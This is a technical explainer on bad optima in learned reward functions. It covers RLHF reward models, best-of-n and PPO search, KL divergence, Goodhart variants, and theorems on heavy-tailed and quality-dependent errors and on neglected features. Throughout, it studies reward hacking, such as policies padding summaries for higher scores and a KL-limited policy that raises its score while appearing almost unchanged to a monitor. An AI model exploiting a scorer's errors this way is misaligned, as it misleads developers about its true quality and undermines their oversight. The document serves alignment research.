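# How common bad optima are in learned reward functions under strong optimisation

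## What a bad optimum is and how optimisation pressure is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores any output of an AI system. Developers train it on judgements, usually people's choices between two outputs, because qualities such as helpfulness have no formula and asking a person about every output would cost too much. They then adjust the AI system so that its outputs score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), it was central to building InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and has since become a standard way of training language models.

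Developers care about the true reward, meaning how good the output is by their own standard, but they can compute only a stand-in, the proxy reward, which here is the reward model's score. The two agree on most ordinary outputs, but a search for ever higher scores may end somewhere they disagree. A bad optimum is an output, or a way of behaving, with a near-maximal proxy reward and a low true reward. Whether bad optima are rare exceptions or the normal result of a hard search is disputed, partly because people use the words "bad", "common" and "hard" loosely.

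Rewards that a program computes by fixed rules, such as whether code passes its tests, are a different kind of proxy and appear here only for comparison.

### Training a scorer from comparisons

The running example is a reward model that scores summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took Reddit posts, produced several summaries of each, and paid people to pick the better of two, gathering about 65,000 choices. Their reward model was a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number for a post and its summary.

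To turn choices into scores they used a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If summary A has score r(A) and summary B has score r(B), the formula gives the probability that a person picks A:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked; with a gap of 3 points, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. If the labeller picked B, training shifts the parameters to bring the two scores closer or reverse their order.

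The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 fit a choice just as well as scores of 2 and 1. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can determine only relative scores. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scale so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. When a labeller picks the better of two poor summaries, the data also doesn't record that both were poor.

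Such a scorer has to be wrong somewhere. The summaries in this experiment ran to at most 48 tokens (word pieces), and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^220 strings of that length, but the scorer was trained on about 65,000 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues list the causes as the model's limited capacity and the small amount of training data, which comes from a narrow range of summaries. The labels are also noisy. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a test set, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Accuracy improved slowly, by about 1.1% when the data doubled and about 1.8% when the model's size doubled.

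None of this shows which outputs the scorer gets wrong. A scorer could misjudge millions of unremarkable summaries in the middle of its range without affecting a search for high scores, as long as it judged the best ones correctly. Errors become a problem when they correlate with a feature that the search can increase.

Length is such a feature. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether the scorer ranked the edited version higher. The larger scorer did so for 82.8% of all edits, close to the 84.1% achieved by a separate group of people. When the edit also made the summary shorter, the scorer's figure fell to 62.6%, while the people's fell only to 76.4%.

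Later work found the same fault elsewhere, sometimes in a much stronger form. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a question-answering system against a reward model. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in score remained, because the rest came from writing longer answers. On technical questions, 53% remained. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using concise correct answers of about 171 words and padded versions of about 477. All five showed a length bias. An older model did no better than chance at telling right from wrong answers of ordinary length, but often ranked the right answer first when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against padding, tended instead to give correct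 answers lower scores for being long.

### Two ways of searching for a high score

We can think of the AI system as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The base policy is the system before anyone optimises it for the reward.

Best-of-n is the simplest search. It draws n outputs from the base policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no training, and it uses only the order of the scores, so the margin by which an output wins makes no difference.

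Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes the high scorers more probable and the low scorers less so. Then the cycle repeats from the new policy, so the search can move a long way in small steps. To limit how far it goes, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score:

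reward = r(output) − β · log( π(output) / π₀(output) )

Here π is the current policy, π₀ the base policy, and β a number that the developers choose. The penalty lowers the reward for an output that has become much more probable than it was under the base policy. Stiennon and colleagues use it to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep outputs similar to those in the reward model's training data.

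The policy that best satisfies this objective gives each output a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Suppose the base policy writes two summaries equally often, and their scores are one point apart. The higher-scoring summary becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. Unlike in best-of-n, the size of the score matters a great deal here, so one extremely overrated output can in principle receive much of the probability.

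### KL divergence, and what it misses

The usual measure of how hard a search has pressed is the quantity in that penalty, averaged over the optimised policy's outputs. This is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over outputs y drawn from π

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains KL divergence as the amount of optimisation done. It is zero if the policy has not changed from the base policy. If someone keeps only the top 1% of the base policy's outputs, each remaining output becomes 100 times as probable, and the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

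Best-of-n is roughly like keeping the top 1/n of outputs, which suggests a divergence of log n. The usual formula is a little lower:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that a given output beats. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, it has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

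The formula gives 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so best-of-n suits only light optimisation. Reinforcement learning can go much further with a manageable amount of compute. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one of their scorers with β set to 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and these ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the base policy. By the formula, best-of-n would need nearly 500 million samples per summary to reach 19.0 nats.

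*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a base policy with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The paper also proved that the formula is close to exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest output is far below 1. Long free text can meet that condition for moderate n, unlike one-word answers.

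A worse problem than the formula is that very different searches can produce the same number of nats, or as OpenAI put it, "not all nats are equal". Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged best-of-n and PPO outputs with the same average score to be about equally good, although the PPO policy had moved further from the base. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, saw the same pattern and advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. Some movement has nothing to do with reward. For example, a policy that switched all its summaries from British to American spelling would add nats without changing either reward. Gao and colleagues got more similar curves for the two methods when they measured optimisation by the proxy score instead.

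KL divergence can also be small when the change is alarming, because it is an average. A policy might behave exactly like the base policy in 99 cases out of 100 and, in the remaining case, write one particular string that the base policy would produce once in 10^20 draws. Its KL divergence would be about 0.4 nats, slightly less than that of best-of-3 sampling, which has practically no chance of finding the string. KL divergence is therefore a fair gauge of optimisation pressure within one method and set-up, but a much weaker safety limit.

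### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. The slogan is too vague to be a guide to reward models because it doesn't specify why the measure fails or how badly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. Two of them, causal and adversarial, require someone to tamper with the causes of the measure or work against its user, while the other two require only selection.

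Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that inflate the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best. In the simplest model, the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed with equal spread, a summary that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better than average, and one that scores 6 points above is on average 3 points better. Stronger selection therefore still improves the true reward in this model, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues also concluded that this model could not explain a decline. Since their measured true reward rose and then fell, either another effect was at work or the errors had a different distribution.

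Extremal Goodhart is the failure of a proxy outside the range where it was found to be reliable. The human-written summaries in the Reddit data had between 24 and 48 tokens. Within that range, a longer summary can cover more of the post, and labellers tended to favour longer ones, so a scorer that rewards length is partly right. The data don't show whether this holds at 400 tokens. If the score keeps rising with length but quality doesn't, a search that can reach 400 tokens will find bad summaries with high scores.

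Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this mechanism. In one, the true relationship was always curved, but the data covered too narrow a range to show it. In the other, the relationship changes at some boundary, as when wind exceeds the speed that a gauge can measure. A summary longer than the post it summarises could plausibly be an example of the second. Both are errors of extrapolation, and strong optimisation makes them more likely because it pushes the policy towards outputs that the training data barely cover, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Gao and colleagues expected this mechanism to be the main reason for the fall in their experiments.

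### What "common" might mean

The claim that bad optima are common may mean three different things: that nearly every reward model has some, that they make up a large share of the high-scoring outputs, or that optimisers usually end up at them.

Suppose that the summary scorer gives its highest score to a worthless string, the word "and" repeated forty times, and that the base policy produces this string once in a million draws. The string is a bad optimum. Its share of the high-scoring outputs depends on the threshold for a high score. It makes up one in 10,000 of the top 1% of the base policy's outputs, and all of the top millionth. The chance that a search finds it depends on how many samples the search draws. Best-of-64 returns the string about once in 16,000 runs, best-of-60,000 about 6% of the time, and best-of-a-million 63% of the time.

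The share of bad outputs also depends on how outputs are weighted, so a claim about it is incomplete without a weighting. The figures above weight each output by its probability under the base policy. Weighting every possible string equally would give a quite different answer, because almost all strings are gibberish, and if even a tiny fraction of them had inflated scores, they could outnumber all the good summaries.

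It is harder to predict which errors reinforcement learning will reach, because no formula like the one for best-of-n applies. Training can only reinforce what the policy writes, so it may not reach the string of "and"s for a long time, since no series of small improvements leads there. It can reach excessive length gradually, because a summary with a few more words scores slightly higher, which shifts the policy towards longer summaries, and the process repeats. An error that the policy can approach through small increases in reward is far easier to reach than an isolated error of the same size.

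Existence is the easiest of the three claims to establish. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that when every randomised policy is available, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. So for practically any imperfect proxy, some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. The theorem does not give the size of that loss, and it does not address share or reach.

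### How bad is bad

In the mildest kind of bad optimum, the final policy is worse than the best one reached during optimisation. For example, if the base policy's true reward is 0, moderate optimisation might raise it to 1 and heavy optimisation might then lower it to 0.6. The final policy is still better than the base policy. Overoptimisation is the stage where more optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy scores well on new examples too, but its scores no longer reflect what people want.

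A result below 0 is more serious, because the developers would have done better to leave the system alone. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) use this threshold to define reward hacking. Under their definition, the proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as J(π*) < J(π₀), where J is expected true reward, π* is the policy that maximises the proxy and π₀ is the base policy. Skalse and colleagues' definition covers many more cases, because it counts any trade of true reward for proxy reward, however small and whatever the starting policy. Two papers that use different definitions can therefore report very different amounts of "reward hacking" for the same system.

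The third degree is catastrophe, an outcome so bad that a single instance outweighs the good of all the other outputs. Optimising against a summary scorer can hardly cause one. Stiennon and colleagues noted that a reader can catch a wrong summary by looking at the article, and that mistakes in a task like driving would matter far more. Catastrophe also calls for different evidence, because an average over a few thousand outputs can show whether a policy has fallen below its starting point but can easily miss a disaster that happens once in a million outputs.

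### Standing in for the true reward

Nobody can measure the true reward directly. People can judge samples, but tracking the true reward through a long optimisation run takes a great many judgements, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a smaller proxy reward model on the gold model's labels for pairs of outputs, then optimised a policy against the proxy alone. This let them score the policy's outputs with the gold model at every stage, at almost no cost, treating its scores as the true reward.

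The experiment defines the true reward as the gold model's score, so it can be measured exactly, but this leaves out one source of error. Gao and colleagues point out that real labels can differ from what people actually want, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The experiment cannot detect that kind of failure, because the gold model's score defines success. The learned reward model may also share faults with the gold model. If both overrate length, padded summaries score well on both, and the experiment understates the damage.

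## Proofs about when selecting for a high score still selects for quality

Skalse and colleagues' theorem leaves open how much true reward is lost and how likely the loss is. To say more, theorists make assumptions about the scorer's errors. They write the score as a sum:

U = V + X

Here U is an output's proxy reward, V is its true reward, and X = U − V is the error. Each has a probability distribution under the base policy. Splitting U into V and X requires no assumptions, so the results depend on what one then assumes about X.

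If the error X is the same for every output, the proxy U ranks outputs exactly as the true reward V does, so best-of-n returns the same output with either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that an imperfect proxy need not cause a decline in quality. Errors can do harm only if they vary between outputs, and their effect depends on how they vary among the highest-scoring ones.

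### Normal errors

The simplest model of regressional Goodhart takes V and X to be independent and normally distributed. Let both have mean zero, with variances a and b. If a summary has score u and true reward v, its error must be u − v, so the probability density of v given the score is proportional to

e^(−v²/2a) · e^(−(u−v)²/2b)

This is another normal density, and its peak is also its mean. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives v/a = (u − v)/b, and therefore

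average V at score u = u · a / (a + b)

When the variances are equal, the expected true reward is half the score, as before. If V has variance 1 and the error has variance 4, a score of 4 predicts a true reward of only 0.8. With both variances equal to 1, best-of-100 returns a summary with an average score of 3.5 and an average true reward of 1.8. Best-of-1,000 raises these to 4.6 and 2.3. A very noisy scorer of this kind makes selection less effective, but selecting harder never lowers the average true reward.

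### How the tail of the error changes the result

Normal distributions have unusually thin tails. Suppose instead that very large errors are fairly likely. A summary with V = 2 scores above a high threshold t if its error is above t − 2, while one with V = 0 needs an error above t. The probability of an error above t − 2, divided by the probability of an error above t, is the factor by which passing the threshold multiplies the odds of V = 2 against V = 0. The last column of the table gives the average true reward of summaries that score above the threshold when V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

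| Tail of the error | Factor at t = 10 | Factor at t = 100 | Average V as t grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 80 million | about 10^86 | grows without limit |
| Exponential, e^(−x) | 7.4 | 7.4 | levels off at 1 |
| Power law, 1/x³ | 2.0 | 1.06 | returns to 0 |

Under the power law, an error above 100 is only slightly less likely than one above 98, so passing the threshold is almost no evidence of quality. Nearly every summary that passes does so because of an enormous error.

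*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the first and last rows for independent V and X. If the error's tail is thinner than every exponential and V has no upper bound, the average V above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than usual) and V's tail is sufficiently thinner, that average returns to the base policy's average.

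The second result is called "catastrophic Goodhart", although it leaves the developers no worse off than when they started. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post on the same results, the name alludes to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses a skill without becoming much worse than chance at it. When errors are independent of quality, selection cannot favour bad outputs, because a better output always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold as a worse one. The same argument applies to best-of-n.

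The tail of the true reward matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between the score and the true reward V among the top-scoring candidates. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when this correlation falls to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and a strong one when it turns negative, which makes further selection harmful. When V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, exponential errors produce the weak law and power-law errors the strong one. With power-law errors, the average V first rises with selection, then drops sharply back to its starting value. If V also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation instead approaches 1, and the highest scores come from outputs with exceptionally high V.

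They also derived a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. If score and true reward have an overall correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about half of the candidates may be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule is far from universal. In one of their examples, where V and X both follow power laws, selection became harmful only when it kept about one candidate in four million.

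So a developer can't work out from the limit when the decline will start. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated best-of-n with up to 512 samples and errors from the Student t family, which have power-law tails of adjustable thickness. The true reward started to fall in every setting with the thickest tails, but was still rising at 512 samples with the thinnest. In theory, it eventually returns to the average in that case too.

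### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues proved that the KL penalty can fail completely when the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed. For any proxy reward, however high, and any KL divergence from the base policy, however small, some policy achieves that reward within that divergence.

The proof constructs the policy. Choose a number c and a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged, and scale down all other outputs to make room. Since a share c/t of outputs now scores more than t, the average score rises by about c or more. If the base policy exceeds t with probability p, the KL divergence is roughly

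(c/t) · log( (c/t) / p )

If c = 10 and p = 1/t³, then at t = 1,000 the new policy puts 1% of its probability on outputs that the base policy would produce once in a billion draws. The KL divergence is 0.15 nats, about a third of that of best-of-3. At t = one million, the share is one in 100,000 and the divergence is 0.0003 nats, yet the average score still rises by more than 10. With a larger c and a much larger t, the average score can be made as high as desired and the divergence as small as desired. Normally distributed scores don't allow this, because log(1/p) then grows like t²/2, and the shift at t = 1,000 would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

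A language model writes one token at a time, so the construction has to be turned into next-token probabilities. This is possible because the score depends only on the finished text. A token's probability is the share of reweighted texts starting with the tokens written so far that continue with that token.

The true reward V barely changes on average, because almost every output still comes from nearly the old distribution. Kwa and colleagues showed that if V is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly. A developer who monitored only the score and the KL divergence would see a huge gain in score and a policy that seemed almost unchanged.

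This theorem is about which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, training would more likely drive up both the score and the KL divergence, which might still improve V. They are more pessimistic about capping the divergence or holding it at a target by adjusting the penalty. They argue informally that making a rare error more extreme uses up some of the allowed divergence, and that in their toy model the policy loses less score by giving up ordinary quality than by committing the error less often.

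A real scorer also takes texts of limited length as input, so it has finitely many possible inputs and a highest possible score. Strictly speaking, its scores therefore cannot be heavy-tailed, but the theorem is relevant if they look heavy-tailed over the range that a search can reach. Developers can also prevent the problem by limiting scores to a fixed range. This has a drawback when the true values can be extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading system, which would lose any incentive to take huge gains and losses into account.

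Best-of-n cannot produce the policy in the proof, because it never makes an output more than n times as probable as it was under the base policy. The policy at t = 1,000 makes some outputs ten million times as probable. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives large probability ratios more weight. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average probability ratio, whereas KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm. The two example policies are 11.5 and 18.4 nats from the base policy by Rényi divergence of order 2, compared with 0.15 and 0.0003 by KL divergence.

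Zhang and colleagues proved that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average proxy reward finite for a class of tails heavier than exponential but thinner than any power law. For the same class, the proxy reward under best-of-n grows only like a power of log n. Both results limit the proxy reward, but they don't guarantee quality. In Gui and colleagues' analysis of bounded true rewards, independent heavy-tailed errors still cause the average true reward under best-of-n to return to the base policy's average as n grows.

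With thin-tailed, independent errors, the KL penalty works well. The optimal policy's factor e^(U/β) equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), and if V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The true reward is therefore the same as if the developers had optimised V itself with the same β, although the errors add to the KL divergence. As β approaches zero, V grows without limit, provided it has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues state this theorem for all light-tailed errors, but exponential errors are an exception, because once β is small enough, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite and no optimal policy exists.

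### When the error depends on quality

Kwa and colleagues' tests of open reward models suggested light tails. If errors are also independent of quality, stronger optimisation should keep raising the true reward, yet in experiments the true reward has risen and then fallen. They suspect that the errors are not independent, but allow that a better search might still find heavy tails. Independence is certainly doubtful for the summary scorer, because padding a summary makes it worse but inflates its score, so the error grows as quality falls.

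The weaker condition that the scorer is right on average at every level of quality is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise the error is zero, so the scorer judges very good and very bad summaries perfectly. The footnote says that the average V among summaries scoring above a threshold t approaches 0 as t grows, but a direct calculation appears to give 1.

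A summary can score above a high t in two ways. Either V exceeds t, which has a probability that falls roughly like e^(−t²/2), or V lies in the noisy band and a large error makes up the difference, which has a probability that falls roughly like e^(−t²/8). For large t the second is far more likely. Within the band, a summary of quality v needs an error above t − v, which has a probability roughly proportional to e^(−(t−v)²/8). Expanding the square gives a factor e^(tv/4), which favours larger v more strongly as t increases. Among summaries that score above t, V therefore concentrates near 1, the top edge of the band.

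The footnote's conclusion still holds after the correction: V stays bounded, whereas independent normal errors would let it grow without limit. But the limit is a poor guide to what a developer would see. Numerical integration gives an average V of 0.74 above a threshold of 1, which keeps the top 37% of outputs. Above 3.5, which keeps the top 3%, the average falls to 0.31. It recovers to 0.57 above a threshold of 10, but only about one output in two million scores that high. In practice, average V would therefore rise and then fall as the threshold increased, even with thin tails and no bias at any level of quality.

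The outcome would be worse if the scorer were noisy about bad summaries. If the band ran from −2 to −1, the same calculation would give a limit of −1, well below the base policy's average of 0. Gui and colleagues proved more generally that if errors are normally distributed with a spread that depends on V, and V is bounded, best-of-n drives V towards the level where the spread is widest. This is because, at a very high score s, the probability of the required error depends on s² divided by the variance, which outweighs any fixed difference in quality. They simulated six settings in which the errors widened as quality fell. In four, the true reward showed a clear downturn within 512 samples, with the largest drop being 1.9 on a scale from −1.7 to 1.7. One of the failing scorers had a rank accuracy of 83%.

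Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out a similar case for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores. Right answers have the higher mean, but wrong answers have the wider spread. With few samples the means decide the contest and selection helps. With many samples the spreads decide it, and the share of right answers eventually falls to zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

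n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

The formula is an approximation for large n and doesn't give the exact peak, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to the spread of wrong answers' scores. If right answers' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, n* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, n* is about 3,000, and at 1.1 it is about 5 × 10^21, far beyond any search. The chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one rises only from 71% to 75% across these cases, so accuracy on pairs alone would hardly distinguish a scorer that fails almost at once from one that never fails in practice.

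When a scorer's error is heavy-tailed and depends on quality, selecting for high scores can lower the true reward without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has a slightly thicker tail for worse outputs. As selection becomes stricter, the highest scores come from worse and worse outputs, and the average true reward goes to minus infinity. The example is artificial, but it shows that checking the scorer's bias and variance at every quality level is not enough to rule out this failure.

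A 2025 follow-up to that work dropped the independence assumption more generally. It found that when both the true reward and the error are light-tailed, dependence doesn't change which kind of Goodhart effect occurs. It also gave an example with a light-tailed true reward and a heavy-tailed error in which overoptimisation occurs. The light-tailed finding offers limited reassurance because the categories of Goodhart effect are broad. In the noisy-band example, both distributions are light-tailed, but dependence still imposes a ceiling of 1 on improvement that would otherwise be endless.

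### How many times best-of-n can change direction

Dependence can take so many forms that a theorem covering all of them would be valuable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) offered one for best-of-n that makes no assumption about tails or independence. Since only the order of the scores matters, the paper treats the true reward as a function of an output's rank u, the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score lower. The theorem states that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. That would leave four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. A developer who saw the true reward start to fall after a rise would then know that the best n had passed and could stop there.

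The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose that outputs ranked between 0.5 and 0.9 have a true reward of 1, as do those above 0.999, and all others have a true reward of 0. The average under best-of-n is

0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n

It changes direction twice, rising from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falling to 0.05 at n = 45, and rising again to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The proof relies on a theorem about how often an average can change sign when the function being averaged stays fixed, but in the proof that function changes with n.

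Gui and colleagues supply the condition that makes the result correct: the average true reward, plotted against score rank, must have a single peak. As n varies, the true reward under best-of-n can have no more peaks and troughs than this curve. It therefore has at most one peak, and Khalaf and colleagues' stopping rule is safe.

One more sample changes the result only if it beats the current best, and the gain or loss is then the difference in the curve's height between the two ranks. With n samples already drawn, the chance that the new one moves the best from below a given rank u to above it is u^n · (1 − u). This is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of the extra sample depends mostly on the curve around the 90th percentile at n = 9, and around the 99.9th at n = 999. As n grows, this region moves along the curve from left to right. The search can blur two bends in the curve into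 one, but it cannot create a new bend.

### Estimating the curve from samples

According to the proofs, whether best-of-n selects for quality depends on a single curve, especially its far right end, which is hard to measure. Gui and colleagues proved that if two scorers' curves differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, their results under best-of-n differ by at most n · δ times the range of the true reward. If a scorer's top 1 in 100,000 outputs were all worthless, best-of-100 would lose at most 0.1% of the range, too little for an ordinary test to detect. But best-of-1,000,000 would return a worthless output almost every time. A finite sample therefore cannot show that the curve keeps rising beyond the ranks it contains.

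Scores are of little help without true rewards, because a wide spread among the top scores could come from excellent outputs or from large errors. Gui and colleagues compared 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers scored in the top eighth were better than average. All six exceptions were in programming. In one, accuracy peaked at two samples and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 32. In three others, any selection reduced accuracy, by 8 to 17 points at 32 samples.

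The spread of the highest scores, measured without looking at correctness, poorly predicted when limiting n would help. A direct measure of correctness among the top scores predicted this very well, but so did ordinary rank accuracy. In these models, the dangerous cases in Yano and colleagues' formula, where similar accuracies accompany very different turning points, therefore do not seem to have been typical. The comparison covers only modest searches, because 32 answers provide almost no information about the best one in a thousand.

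## Proofs about neglected features and about ranking behaviour

The tail theorems describe a proxy's errors by their probabilities. Theorists have also proved results about proxies that leave out something people care about or rank whole policies in the wrong order. These proofs need no assumption about tails.

### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world by a list of features that people value. True utility, their name for the true reward, rises with every feature. The cost of a state also rises with every feature, and only states whose cost is within a fixed budget are feasible. Each feature has a minimum value. The proxy rises with some of the features and does not depend on the rest.

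They prove that if optimisation settles on the feasible state with the highest proxy value, every feature the proxy ignores is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to increase a feature that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy value, so the original state could not have had the highest one.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. (Squares also grow for negative numbers, so this works as a resource limit only if no feature can fall below zero.) Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 and the other two at 6, for a total of 18, and that the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the optimiser raises those two together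 and lowers the others together, utility rises to its maximum of 20, where all four features equal 5. Continuing the trade then lowers utility to 14.1, where revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero.

A summary scorer might ignore accuracy if labellers chose between summaries without checking them against the post. The proof gives reason to expect accuracy to fall only if it competes with a feature that raises the score. The two plausibly compete in a 48-token summary, since a qualification takes up room that a more appealing claim could fill.

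### How low the minimum is

A state with every ignored feature at its minimum need not be terrible. To find out when it is, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduce a compactness condition. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states that are within the budget and have utility of at least u, disregarding the minimums, is compact. Here, compact means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either over budget or worse than u.

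They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete proxy, any feature it ignores and any utility level u, fully optimising the proxy ends at utility u or below once that feature's minimum is low enough. Apart from some technical requirements, the condition holds if each feature adds less and less utility per unit of cost as it grows, with this ratio falling to zero.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that much depends on how low counts as "low enough". Neth's example has two features, x and y, each with a minimum of zero. The budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, true utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The proxy is highest when y = 0 and x = log₂ 19, or about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25 there. Optimising the proxy therefore lowers true utility from 6 if the starting point is (3, 3), but raises it from 4 if the starting point is (2, 2).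 The compactness condition holds in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the starting point. For the second start to end in a loss, y's minimum would have to be below about −0.26. With a minimum of −10, true utility would end near −5.7.

Even from (2, 2), utility may fall during optimisation. If the optimiser spends the unused budget first, x reaches 4 while y is still 2, and utility is 6. It then gives up both units of y for the last quarter-unit of x. The final state is better than the starting point but much worse than the best state reached, which is the mildest kind of bad optimum.

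Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a floor. If utility can never drop below some number u, then every feasible state has utility of at least u, including states in which some features are arbitrarily low. The set of such states is therefore unbounded, and so not compact. Replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) ranks all states as before but keeps utility between 0 and 1. Optimising x still leads to the same corner, but the theorem no longer applies. Utility now falls from 0.998 at (3, 3) to 0.986 at the corner, so how serious the loss appears depends on the scale.

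Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at the start, some ignored feature is above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start.

Combined with the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that fully optimising the proxy misses the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it ends with lower utility than it started with. In the example, the best state is x = y = 3.32, with a utility of 6.64, so Minimal Balance holds from either start. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). Neither condition implies catastrophe, which depends on how bad the minimums are, a question for arguments like those in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026).

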